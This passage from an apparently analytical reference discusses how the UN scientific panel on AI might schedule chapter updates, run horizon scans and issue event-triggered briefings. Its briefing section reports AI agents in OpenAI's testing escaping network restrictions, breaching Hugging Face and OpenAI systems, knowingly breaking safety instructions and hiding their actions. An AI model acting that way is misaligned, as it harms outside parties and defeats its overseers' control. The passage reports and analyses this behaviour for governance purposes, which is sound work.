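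This comes to eight scheduled group documents and one annual report a year. Readers who follow the drafts get a new text on each subject every six months instead of every twelve, so the newest evidence they have is three months younger on average. This schedule requires 60 to 80 more experts. Morse and colleagues doubted that the committee's own members could staff the groups and write everything within a year.

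The proposal is modular, but all four groups have the same schedule. The impacts group would report on employment twice a year, although findings there change slowly. It would also have to cover both jobs and climate, which call for different evidence and people. Morse and colleagues chose the topics partly because they would interest a wide range of states and bring in experts from more regions and disciplines. Those are good reasons for a UN body, but choosing topics this way can produce chapters that are awkward to update.

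### What the UN panel does instead

The UN General Assembly adopted little of this structure. Its resolution has no council of states and names no working groups, though the panel may set them up "as needed" and consult outside experts informally. The resolution does not provide for the groups to publish their own reports.

The panel formed seven groups, one for each domain of its report. Bengio described them to the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, according to UN Transcripts' automatic transcript, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Members ranked the groups and chose where they could contribute most. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule but had no extra say over its content. Any member could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings, and the whole panel met weekly. After a meeting in Madrid in April, the panel added a small editorial group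 with at least one volunteer from each of the seven.

| | Morse and colleagues' proposal | The UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Working groups | Four, fixed in the founding resolution | Seven, which the members chose themselves |
| Size of a group | 15 to 20 outside experts | Five or six members on average, if each joined one |
| What groups publish | A report or update every six months | Nothing separately; all seven chapters came out together |
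| Shorter reports | Ad hoc reports from a group | Thematic briefs from the panel |
| Annual report | Built from reports the groups have already published | First one due in 2027 |

The panel therefore works in modules but publishes its main report as a whole. Its first thematic brief, published on 21 September, covered AI agents that breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. Another brief, on how countries can build the capacity to use AI, had appeared by 20 November, according to the UN Innovation Network's library entry *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. That brief's subject is close to that of the proposed accessibility group.

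Neither brief updates a chapter. The September brief covers agent behaviour, security and governance, which the July report divides among three chapters. Readers have to work out which passages of the main report it affects, as they do with the Key Updates.

The panel released the September brief as an "advance unedited version", according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). This resembles the preliminary drafts in Morse and colleagues' scheme, but in UN practice the label usually means only that the wording is still being edited. A preliminary draft in the scheme would have one working group's approval and still await the Expert Committee's comments.

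Faster publication may also mean less checking. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. He contrasted the panel with the UN's climate and biodiversity bodies, whose cycles of six to seven years and three years, respectively, leave time for extensive review. Still, the seven groups already exist, and the resolution does not appear to stop the panel from issuing a revised chapter as a thematic brief. The panel would then need a way to decide which chapters to revise first.

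### The square-root rule

The following calculation is an illustration made for this reference. Suppose a chapter loses value at a steady rate of *a* units per year as its subject changes, and its authors update it every *T* years. The loss grows from zero just after an update to *aT* just before the next, so it averages *aT*/2. The lag before publication adds the same amount under any schedule, so it does not affect the choice of *T*.

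If each update costs c, the chapter costs c/T a year. With a yearly budget of B for all chapters, the authors should choose the intervals that

minimise the sum of aT/2, subject to the sum of c/T = B

Lengthening a chapter's interval slightly raises its loss at the rate a/2 and saves money at the rate c/T². At the best schedule the ratio between the two, aT²/2c, must be the same for every chapter. If it were not, the authors could reduce the total loss by moving money from a chapter with a low ratio to one with a high ratio. It follows that

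T = k × √(c/a)

where k is the same for all chapters and just large enough to keep the total within budget: k = (sum of √(ac)) / B. The interval is proportional to the square root of c/a. A chapter that loses value four times as fast as another, at the same cost per update, should come out twice as often.

For example, three chapters might have rates of 9, 4 and 1, with a cost of 1 per update and an annual budget of 3, enough to update each chapter once a year. The square roots of the rates are 3, 2 and 1, so k is (3 + 2 + 1)/3 = 2, and the update intervals are 2/3 of a year, one year and two years.

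| Rate of loss (a) | Loss with yearly updates | Best interval | Loss at best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.5 | 8 months | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 months | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 24 months | 1 |
| Total | 7 | | 6 |

The better schedule lowers the total loss by 14%. If the fastest chapter has a rate of 25 instead of 9, the best intervals are 6.4, 16 and 32 months, and the loss is 29% lower than with yearly updates (10.7 compared with 15).

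These gains are modest for such large differences in speed. A second update each year halves a chapter's average loss, but a third saves only another sixth of the original amount. The money for these extra updates comes from slower chapters, which get worse. When updates cost the same for every chapter, the proportion saved equals the variance of the square roots of the rates, divided by the average rate. Unless the rates differ greatly, their square roots are close together and the saving is small.

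Updating chapters in direct proportion to how fast they change overdoes the adjustment. If a chapter that changes nine times as fast gets nine times as many updates, the same budget gives intervals of about 6, 14 and 56 months and a total loss of 7, the same as updating every chapter yearly. Errors in the estimated rates matter much less. If an editor thought the fastest chapter's rate was 18 when it was really 9, the schedule would have a loss of 6.2 instead of 6.

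Review can cancel the gain from separate schedules. Suppose each round of review takes a fixed amount R of the budget, however many chapters it covers. A yearly edition needs one round, while chapters on separate schedules need one for each update, unless some updates coincide. If the budget of 3 covers the yearly edition and its review, writing a chapter takes 1 − R/3, and an update with its own review takes 1 + 2R/3. The best separate schedule then has a loss of 6 × (1 + 2R/3), which reaches the yearly edition's loss of 7 when R is 0.25. The single edition is therefore better if a shared review takes more than a twelfth of the yearly budget. With rates of 25, 4 and 1, the limit is about a fifth.

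The UN panel could easily exceed both limits. According to UN Transcripts, most members attended two or three meetings a week, including the plenary, while they wrote the July report. If all 40 members had to review every chapter before its release, separate schedules would probably do more harm than good. Morse and colleagues avoid most of this extra work by letting a working group release a preliminary draft on its own approval.

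### Four subjects

Nobody has measured how fast chapters on AI lose value. An evidence record would eventually help, because editors could count how many important claims in each chapter had changed at each check. For now, editors have to estimate the rates using their own judgement, and they should consider both how much news there is and how much an outdated text would mislead a policymaker.

Cyber capability is the clearest case for frequent updates. The July report shows that the best score on CyberGym, a test in which an AI agent must reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year. Firefox browser developers, helped by advanced models, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. CyberGym scores cannot rise by another 60 points, but a government relying on the year-old figure would have misjudged what attackers could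 do.

The right schedule for a chapter on safeguards is less obvious. It may need frequent updates even though the September brief found that safeguards were not advancing at the pace of capabilities. Policymakers need to know whether the safeguards are good enough, and the answer can change when models become more capable, even if the safeguards stay the same.

Labour-market findings change slowly, for the reasons already given. The environmental effects of AI may be changing quickly, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found no standard way to measure and report them over a system's whole life. Authors who updated the environmental chapter after six months would therefore have little new to cite. Updates may also take more work, because the authors have to piece together figures that companies report in different ways. If updating this chapter took four times as much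 work as updating the others, the interval between its updates should be twice as long as theirs. If reporting improved, the chapter would go out of date faster and should be updated more often.

In the table, the four chapters have assumed rates of 16, 9, 1 and 1, equal costs, and a budget of four updates a year. The last column adds a rule that no chapter may go more than 18 months without an update.

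| Chapter | Assumed rate | Best interval | With an 18-month maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability | 16 | 7 months | 8 months |
| Safeguards | 9 | 9 months | 10.5 months |
| Labour market | 1 | 27 months | 18 months |
| Environment | 1 | 27 months | 18 months |
| Total loss (13.5 if all are yearly) | | 10.1 | 10.7 |

The same figures show how much a badly drawn chapter boundary can add to the loss. If cyber capability and the environment had to share a chapter, as they do in the July report, the best update interval for both would be about ten months and the total loss would be 12.1. This would erase more than half of the gain over yearly updates, because the authors would update the environmental half more often than necessary and the cyber half too rarely.

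### Neglect of slow chapters

A chapter that is not due for an update for 27 months may get no attention in that time. Its experts would take on other work, and the staff would come to see the frequently updated chapters as the real assessment. The slow schedule could then seem correct even when it is wrong, because a subject appears not to change if nobody looks for new evidence on it.

Evidence also tends to arrive slowly on the subjects many governments care about most. At the June briefing, the Philippines and Bangladesh asked about jobs, the United Arab Emirates asked about energy and water, and Morocco wanted the panel to explain what AI does for development as well as its risks. A schedule that updated cyber capability four times as often as employment could look to those delegates like a ranking of whose problems matter. Their concern would be reasonable if the schedule depended only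 on the volume of new research, because panel members found that the economic evidence is biased towards rich countries, large firms and formal jobs.

A maximum interval is the usual safeguard for anything that people might forget to inspect. In this example, a limit of 24 months barely raises the total loss, and one of 18 months keeps more than four fifths of the gain over yearly updates. The 18-month limit also suits the UN panel better because its members serve for three years. A group with a 27-month interval would update its chapter only once in a term and could not apply what it learned to a second update. A limit of 12 months would be too short, because the slow chapters would take half the budget and every chapter would return to a yearly schedule unless someone paid for more updates.

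Authors can meet a publication deadline without searching properly. At the deadline, they should either revise the chapter or sign a dated statement that lists what they searched and explains why the text still stands. Such a statement should take days instead of months. It would also help the panel produce its required annual report, because members could reprint a slow-changing chapter with the date of its last check and spend the time on chapters that had changed.

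## Short notes on possible future risks

Some possible risks have too little evidence to fill a chapter, even one that is updated often. Authors can leave such a risk out until researchers have studied it, or publish a short note on what might happen and what to watch for. These notes come from horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later.

### What horizon scanning is

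Horizon scanning looks for weak signals, which *Trouble on the horizon*, an article on invasive species, describes as early signs of issues that current research ignores or treats as marginal. The article criticizes ecologists for often using the term for near-term predictions of which species will arrive, and adds that a survey of hot topics is not a scan either. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, because a poll asking researchers which risks worry them most would probably return the risks already in the annual reports.

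Other ways of studying risk need more than a weak signal to start from. In July 2026, for example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that new risks may arise when several AI agents interact, and that tests of single agents cannot detect them. An incident monitor would record such a failure after it happened. Assessors would weigh the studies of such failures once there were enough of them. A forecaster would give the probability of a defined event by a defined date.

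Scanners decide only whether a possible risk is new, plausible and serious enough for someone to start watching it. They often cannot give a useful probability, because nobody has yet defined the event. A good note defines it so that forecasters can estimate its probability later.

### How a scan works

Conservation biologists have run a global horizon scan every year since 2009, and many national and specialist groups have copied them. Most use a version of the Delphi method, in which experts score a list anonymously, discuss it and score it again. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* (Seymour, Tolley and colleagues, 2026) describes how 14 specialists looked for issues that could matter over the next five to ten years.

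| Step | What the South African group did | Issues left |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Searched for about four months; each member submitted three or four issues | 51 |
| Score | Each member scored every issue out of 1,000, working alone | 24 |
| Discuss | Met online for seven hours, with ten minutes for each issue | 25, after one addition |
| Score again | Repeated the scoring alone | 12 |
| Merge and publish | Combined four overlapping issues into two | 10 |
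| Review | Proposed a new look about every five years | |

Horizon scanners search widely because weak signals rarely appear first in journals. For *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators identifies world-leading legislation*, 18 experts asked colleagues and searched recent papers, official reports, news, blogs, podcasts and social media. People scanning for AI risks would also search developers' test reports and technical forums.

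The South African group merged overlapping issues at the end, whereas the 20 experts in *Emerging threats and opportunities to managed bee species in European agricultural systems* grouped similar submissions before anyone scored them, and separated threats from opportunities. Merging early is safer, because three versions of one signal can split the votes so that none is selected. The organisers should still record how many people submitted each signal, since several independent submissions are some evidence that it is real.

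Both groups scored each issue on a single scale. On the bee scan's scale, 1 meant a well-known issue unlikely to have much impact and 100 meant a poorly known issue likely to have a large one. That scale has no obvious place for a familiar issue with a large impact. An AI scan would do better with separate scores for novelty, plausibility and impact, which would also show readers why a signal made the list. Novelty depends on who is scoring. Scientists had known for decades about one of the South African issues, the water cycle through soil and plants, but fewer than half the group had heard of it.

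Several precautions kept status from deciding the result. Members did not know who had proposed an issue, and the proposer did not speak first. Two other members, also anonymous, acted as "cynics" and looked for weaknesses in each issue. An AI scan would need these rules even more, because many of the people best placed to notice a signal work for the companies concerned.

Seymour and colleagues turned the scores into ranks and added up the ranks. This stops generous scorers from dominating, but it favours issues that everyone finds fairly interesting over issues that two people find alarming. The UN panel has a similar problem with its main report. Its co-chair Maria Ressa told the General Assembly in June 2026 that agreement among 40 scientists pulls a text towards the centre, and that delegates would receive "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to UN Transcripts. Notes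 on future risks could include the stronger concerns that the main report leaves out. Organisers could reserve one or two places for signals that a few members rank first and the rest rank low.

The conservation timetable would be too slow for AI. The South African group met in May 2025 and published in March 2026, whereas the main AI reports have a lag of about two months. Little of the group's ten-month delay comes from the method, since two rounds of scoring and a one-day meeting could probably fit into a month.

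### What a note should contain

Two pages are enough for a signal, and a longer text would start to look like an assessment. The example in the table is hypothetical except for the UN panel's statement about interacting agents.

| Part of the note | Example, dated December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Headline | If AI agents from different companies interact widely, they may cause failures that tests of single agents would miss |
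| Signal | The UN panel's July 2026 statement and the studies it cites |
| Route to harm | One agent acts on another's mistake, and the error spreads before a person notices |
| Best objection | Companies may restrict outside agents so tightly that errors stay small |
| Scores out of 10 | Novelty 5, plausibility 7, impact 8, each with the range of individual scores |
| Would confirm it | A documented failure in ordinary use among agents that had each passed their own safety tests |
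| Would count against it | Six months of wide use, with good incident reporting and no such failure |
| What to do now | Ask companies to log interactions between agents |
| Lapses | December 2027, unless new evidence justifies renewal |

The tests for confirming or refuting the signal are the hardest part to write. Almost any event could seem to confirm a note warning that "AI may weaken social trust", and nothing could refute it. If the participants cannot agree on what would count against a signal, they should not publish it. They also need to name a place where someone would notice the failure the note warns about, because a lack of reports is weak evidence against the risk if nobody is in a position to report it.

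Seymour and colleagues also rated each of their ten final issues for scientific certainty and agreement in society, to show what kind of response it needed. Such ratings would suit AI. Only one issue, the harm that utility poles do to wildlife, scored well on both. Research alone would not settle the others, because people disagreed about what to do. The team grouped the issues by theme instead of rank, since the final ranking was uncertain and readers might have ignored the issues at the bottom.

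Once published, each note would also need an entry in the evidence record, marked as a signal so that nobody counts it as a finding.

### How well scans have done

The best-known test came in 2019, when Sutherland and colleagues reviewed the first global conservation scan. Seymour and colleagues report that, of the 15 issues the scan had listed ten years earlier, five had become major global issues and another six had grown moderately in importance. The success rate is therefore 33% if only the first five count, or 73% if the other six count too.

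Either figure is respectable for issues that few people had heard of, but Sutherland led both the scan and the review. The figures also cover only the issues on the list, so they don't measure how many important developments the scan missed. To measure that, a reviewer would have to start with the major issues of 2019 and check which ones the scan had included.

South Africa's previous scan, in 2020, shows how difficult it can be to score a single issue. It listed the spread of animal diseases to people just before Covid-19. But the participants were thinking about how health policy might encourage conservation, and did not foresee the consequence that mattered most to conservation, which was lockdowns that eliminated more than 40% of the country's tourism jobs.

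Health services have tested their scans more formally. Many countries run early-warning systems for new drugs and devices, and England's was designed to give notice of those likely to have a significant impact within two to three years, according to Doos et al. (2016). Evaluators compared predictions by the main British system with experts' opinions three to five years later, and found that it had flagged 71% of the technologies that turned out to matter. Scanning for AI risks is probably harder, because an AI developer can release a new ability with little notice. A new drug goes through a long development process before its maker applies for approval, so scanners know where to look.

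### The chemicals panel

On 20 June 2025, 98 governments set up the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution. Horizon scanning is the first of its five functions, and neither the UN's climate panel nor its biodiversity panel has an equivalent, according to Pavoncello, Marzeddu and colleagues in *From Launch to Legacy*. Industry uses about 350,000 chemicals, most of them with little or no safety data, so no panel could assess them all.

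The chemicals panel does not appear to have started scanning. Its first plenary, in February 2026, drew over 700 participants but ended without rules of procedure, an agenda, a trust fund or any decision on work between sessions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026). Delegates agreed on 12 of the 50 rules in a second reading and barely discussed the expert committee meant to do the scientific work. They left the date of a resumed session to the panel's officers. One observer thought even 2030 would be "very ambitious" for the first assessments.

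Even with rules, the panel would still need a way to search so many fields, people to do it, and money to pay them. Pavoncello and colleagues point out that choosing among emerging issues involves value judgements about risk, economic impact and what regulators can do. Governments with large chemical industries may therefore care a great deal about who draws up the list. Some members wanted the plenary to meet only every second year, which would be a serious handicap if the plenary had to approve each list.

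### What "early warning" means for the UN panel on AI

The UN panel on AI has members, working groups and publications, but no stated duty to scan for possible future risks. The United Nations still calls it an "early-warning system and evidence engine" that helps governments separate signal from noise. On the same web page, the UN answers the question of how the panel will keep up with AI by referring to regular scientific assessments that help policymakers anticipate risks. "Early warning" here seems to mean getting good evidence to every government sooner.

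Other officials use the idea in much the same way. Secretary-General António Guterres said in February 2026 that the panel would help countries anticipate effects such as risks to children or labour markets (UN News, 2026). Researchers already study both subjects, and the July report covers them. In June, General Assembly President Annalena Baerbock asked for assessments that separate evidence from speculation and also identify risks as they emerge. A panel can't fully do both, because interpreting the earliest signs of a risk nearly always requires some speculation.

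The panel appears to have published no procedure for scanning for new issues. The July report suggests subjects for future briefs, such as child safety, space and financial markets, but does not describe how members would look for issues that nobody has raised. It cites a foresight study by the AI Alliance Network, which held 21 foresight sessions and 32 in-depth interviews. In June, Bengio mentioned a possible mechanism for consulting outside experts, which the panel could use to collect signals of new issues.

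The panel's first thematic brief was a response to the breach of Hugging Face. Bengio said on its release that researchers had long warned of three conditions that could together lead to a loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it (Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026)). A note written a year earlier could have listed those conditions and what to watch for. The panel did not exist in time to write one, but it could now do so for other risks, and could devote one brief a year to signals to watch for.

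### How many notes would be false alarms

Even a good scan produces many false alarms, because few weak signals turn out to matter. Suppose scanners collect 100 signals, of which 5 will matter, and they flag 80% of those 5 and 10% of the other 95. On average, they would publish 4 correct notes and 9.5 false alarms, so only about 30% of the notes would be right. The table changes one assumption at a time.

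| Assumption | Correct notes | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
| Scanners catch 95% of the signals that matter | 4.75 | 9.5 | 33% |
| They wrongly flag 5% of the rest | 4 | 4.75 | 46% |
| 10 of the 100 signals matter | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| Only 1 of the 100 matters | 0.8 | 9.9 | 7% |

Scanners who want fewer false alarms should therefore work on rejecting bad signals, since catching more of the good ones barely changes the share of notes that are correct. If a second group checked the 13.5 notes with the same accuracy and made its errors independently, about 3.2 correct notes and 0.95 false alarms would remain. About 77% of the remaining notes would be correct, but the scan would miss 1.8 of the 5 important signals instead of 1. Rescoring by the original group helps less, because its members tend to repeat their own mistakes. A group with a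 fixed quota of ten notes will publish at least eight false alarms in a year with only two real signals.

Whether a 30% hit rate is acceptable depends on what governments do with the notes. If each correct note brings a benefit B and each false alarm costs C, the scan is worthwhile when 4B is greater than 9.5C, which means B must be more than about 2.4 times C. That is easy to achieve if a note leads an official to spend a day asking questions, but much harder if it leads a government to ban a product. Notes should therefore recommend ways to investigate further, and leave regulation to assessments with better evidence.

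With a 30% success rate, each note is also six times as likely to be worth an official's time as a signal picked at random from the original 100, of which only five mattered.

### Keeping notes from passing as findings

The more serious danger is that people will quote speculative notes as findings. A campaigner or company could write that "the UN panel has warned" of something that a dozen members thought worth watching. The notes are meant to help governments without their own experts, but those governments would find it hardest to tell speculation from a finding.

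Separate labels are the simplest protection. The notes could have their own series title and design, and name only the scanners, not the whole panel. But people who quote a sentence usually omit the label, so the headline should express the uncertainty, as "if" and "may" do in the example. Naming only the scanners also has a drawback, because a note without the panel's authority will get less attention.

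An expiry date stops an old signal from circulating as a current one. The false-alarm example can help to set it. Suppose that, if a risk is real, clear evidence takes *m* months to appear on average, with an equal chance of appearing in each month that remains. Each month without evidence then makes the note less likely to be right. Its chance falls back to the original 5% after

lapse time = m × ln(share of important signals caught / share of others wrongly flagged)

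With rates of 80% and 10%, the logarithm is about 2.1. If evidence is expected to take six months to appear, the note should lapse after about a year. If it is expected to take a year, the note should lapse after about two years. This works only if someone is looking for the evidence in the meantime. A lapsed note should stay online with its outcome at the top, since copies will survive elsewhere.

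Published scorecards would show readers how far to trust the series. Each year the scanners would check every expired note against the tests written into it, and an outside group should do the grading. The scanners would also list the year's most important developments and mark those that no earlier note had covered, which the conservation figures don't show. Readers would need several years of results to judge the series, because with 13 or 14 notes a year and a true success rate of 30%, chance alone would typically move a single year's result by about 12 percentage points in either direction. With five years of results combined, the typical error would be under 6 points.

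Graders who check only whether a warning came true would mark some of the best notes as failures. For example, a note about interacting agents might lead companies to add safeguards, and no accident might follow. Graders could put such cases in a separate category and record how companies and governments responded, but they could rarely prove that the note had prevented anything.

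## Briefings triggered by an event or a threshold

A triggered briefing is an unscheduled briefing issued under a rule set in advance, when a specified event occurs or a measurement crosses a threshold. It is meant to fill the gap between scheduled reports. When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems, the UN panel's report was 20 days old and its next one was about ten months away. A body without a preset rule can still publish at short notice, but its members then decide case by case which events deserve a briefing, and outsiders cannot tell why they chose one event over another.

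### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example | Who knows first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | An AI agent damages the systems of an outside company | The developer or the victim | Publicity affects which incidents people hear about |
| Measured capability threshold | A model passes a set score on a test of finding software flaws | The tester | Tests have errors, and some subjects have no good test |
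| Model release | A developer launches its strongest model so far | The developer | Releases are frequent, and independent evidence comes later |
| Request from governments | A group of states asks about a risk to elections | The governments | Political interests can influence the choice of topic |

A threshold seems the most objective of the four, but measurement error can trigger it falsely. Suppose 20 new models a year fall just short of a threshold, and each has a 5% chance of being wrongly measured above it. The chance of at least one false trigger that year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If a second tester with an independent 5% error rate has to confirm each result, the chance falls to about 5%. METR takes one to two weeks to measure a model, so confirmation might add about that much delay.

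Model releases are too frequent to justify a briefing on each one. Anthropic alone published results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in use by June, and announced their successors in November. Governments may also act on a new model faster than a panel can write about it. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) reports that a US Commerce Department directive in June forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, and that the suspension lasted 18 days. A briefing that took a month to write would have appeared after the suspension ended.

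Requests are the most politically sensitive trigger. Governments help choose the questions that the UN's climate and biodiversity bodies study. Oweke recounted for the Council on Foreign Relations that, during the negotiations over the AI panel, developing countries wanted a limited channel for governments to guide its administration, and richer countries strongly opposed any. The resolution lets states question the co-chairs up to twice a year but gives them no right to commission a brief.

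### From ad hoc reports to thematic briefs

The idea of unscheduled reports came from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts that the Secretary-General convened in 2023. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the group's final report of September 2024, recommended a scientific panel that would publish an annual report, quarterly digests on how AI could help with sustainable development, and ad hoc reports on emerging issues, especially new risks and gaps in governance. It did not specify what would trigger an ad hoc report or how soon one should appear.

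Negotiators kept the briefs but dropped the purpose of responding to events. In an outline from February 2025, the United Nations (2025) gave the panel "flexibility to issue specialized briefs" when it thought them necessary. Under the first full draft of the resolution, which the business group ICC (2025) quoted in its comments, working groups would prepare technical briefs "according to research priorities", which suggests a planned programme more than a response to events. The phrase "thematic briefs" had appeared by a revised draft of June 2025 (United Nations, 2025). The resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted in August sets no trigger, deadline or procedure for these briefs.

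The panel has since returned to something like the original purpose. In June 2026 Bengio promised the General Assembly "ad hoc thematic briefs throughout the coming year", according to UN Transcripts. The UN Innovation Network's library entry, *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, described them as addressing developments "as they arise". These are statements of intent, and the panel can still choose not to address a particular development.

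### The brief of 21 September 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past restrictions on their network access. They broke into some systems at Hugging Face and at OpenAI itself, without a person telling them what to do at each stage.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI published early findings | 0 |
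| 24 July | OpenAI promised a technical report, with no date | 3 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports | 36 |
| 21 September | The UN panel published its brief | 62 |

The July dates come from a copy of OpenAI's first announcement (2026) and from Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covered the August reports.

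The brief came out 62 days after the disclosure, and between 113 and 143 days after the activity began, depending on when in May it started. The annual report due in May 2027 would have come more than nine months after the disclosure. For the first 36 of the 62 days (58%), the technical reports were not yet public. The panel then took 26 days to publish, less than half the two-month lag of the main international reports.

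The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* cites disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and wider research. An earlier brief would have had to rely on a company's preliminary account of its own failure. METR's investigation was independent but small. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to a summary reposted by Pacifici (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR said that, except where it had noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period examined, according to Global Issues, so three people could have read only a fraction of them closely.

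The panel members concluded that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards in general were not keeping up with capabilities. They were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Greater capability can make this worse by helping such agents find loopholes. The members also pointed out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, which is a good argument for having an international body study them.

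The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It used "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own, and it distinguished what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do. The panel also warned in its press release against treating this uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. These qualifications were reported less widely than the warning. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) took its headline from the strongest sentence of the press release and did not mention that the panel had declined to give a probability.

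The panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, so its members reviewed options without recommending any. They described how aviation, nuclear power, medicine and cybersecurity manage dangerous systems through practices such as incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. They also discussed civil liability, which makes companies pay for harm they cause, and the difficulty of applying it to advanced AI.

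The panel issued an "advance unedited version" of the brief so that world leaders could have it during the General Assembly's High-level Week. It promised to post updated versions at the same web address and list earlier ones below. Anyone who cites the brief will be able to check whether the text has changed. Readers had no such way to check what effect the Key Updates had on the International AI Safety Report. But the list does not show which claims changed or why, so readers would have to compare the versions themselves unless the panel adds a summary.

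### How the panel chooses its topics

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticised the panel's choice of incident in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They asked why the panel had taken up this incident before all others, and why it had treated the case as a problem of AI agents. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. They said OpenAI had given the agents a fixed goal and no legitimate way to reach it, while the rules against harmful shortcuts were weak or unenforced. They argued that the panel's focus on the model's behaviour had moved attention away from the company and its legal liability.

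Part of this is well supported. Before its models reached Hugging Face, OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that they were breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). That was a failure of oversight, whatever made the agents behave as they did. But the panel defines misalignment as the pursuit of goals that conflict with human intentions, and a system that takes harmful shortcuts because its developer gave it a badly designed goal comes close to that. Both explanations can be true, but they lead to different remedies, and by picking an incident centred on AI agents, the panel made misalignment the natural subject of the brief.

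The second brief, on countries' capacity to use AI, was not prompted by such an event. It came out between 20 November, the date on UNIN's library entry, and 22 November, when Xinhua reported it. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel concluded that countries can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build their own, and that the results depend on data, computing power, skills and institutions. It identified data as the investment with the most potential for reuse and the least current funding. The brief also says that users can get around a model's protections more easily in some languages with little training data, so a system that is safe in English may be less safe in those languages.

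| | September brief | November brief |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI agents and loss of control | Countries' capacity to use AI |
| Event behind it | The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident | None |
| How fast the evidence changes | Within weeks | Mostly over years |
| Meeting it preceded or accompanied | General Assembly's High-level Week | Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados, 23 November |

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI appears to have no published rule for when it writes a brief. In its *FAQ*, the panel says only that members may issue briefs "on topics of their choosing". Oweke pointed out in June that the resolution left the panel's leaders to write their own rules of procedure, and none seem to have appeared since. In July, Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel had not clearly explained how it selected and ranked the topics in its main report.

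The dates suggest that meetings influence the timing of publication at least as much as events do. Both briefs and the July report came out within days of a major international meeting, though three cases are weak evidence because the UN calendar is full. Publishing before meetings would still be sensible, because delegates are more likely to read a brief just before they discuss its subject. But coverage of a risk that emerges in a month without a major meeting may be delayed.

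### The EU's written triggers

Written triggers do exist for companies. The European Commission published the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most advanced models, those that could pose what the Act calls systemic risks.

Companies that sign this chapter must set trigger points in advance for quick evaluations of a model, which they run in addition to full risk assessments. They must justify these points, which can be based on elapsed time, the computing power used in training, the stage of development, or the access that users and the model itself have.

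A different provision covers the model report, in which a company explains to the EU's AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined this explanation. Examples include a material change in the model's abilities or uses, a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, and new evidence that earlier evaluations were inaccurate. If the company plans to change the model, it must finish updating the report before it releases the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed. Each update includes a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why.

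Deadlines for serious incidents are much shorter. A company has five days to send the AI Office a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, whereas the UN brief came 62 days after OpenAI's disclosure. But Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the July incident probably fell outside the reporting rules, because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market.

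The UN panel could not adopt these rules unchanged, because its position is different from a company's. A company has the logs, controls the model and can delay a release until it has finished its assessment. It reports to a regulator, largely in private, and may face penalties under the Act if it fails to meet its obligations. The panel has none of the original evidence and cannot demand it. It also publishes openly, so a hasty mistake could damage its reputation for years. A five-day deadline makes sense for telling a regulator that something has happened, but not for a scientific judgement about what it means.

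The panel could still borrow one feature of the code, which requires a company to state in its model report the foreseeable conditions under which its explanation would stop holding. Panel members could do the same for each main conclusion in their annual report. For example, next to a statement that safeguards usually contain AI agents during testing, they could write that a confirmed escape affecting an outside company would reopen the question. Any later event that met the condition would trigger a briefing, and nobody could accuse the members of choosing the event for its publicity.

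### An example rule

The rule in the table is this reference's own illustration for a body like the UN panel.

| Part | Example rule |
|---|---|
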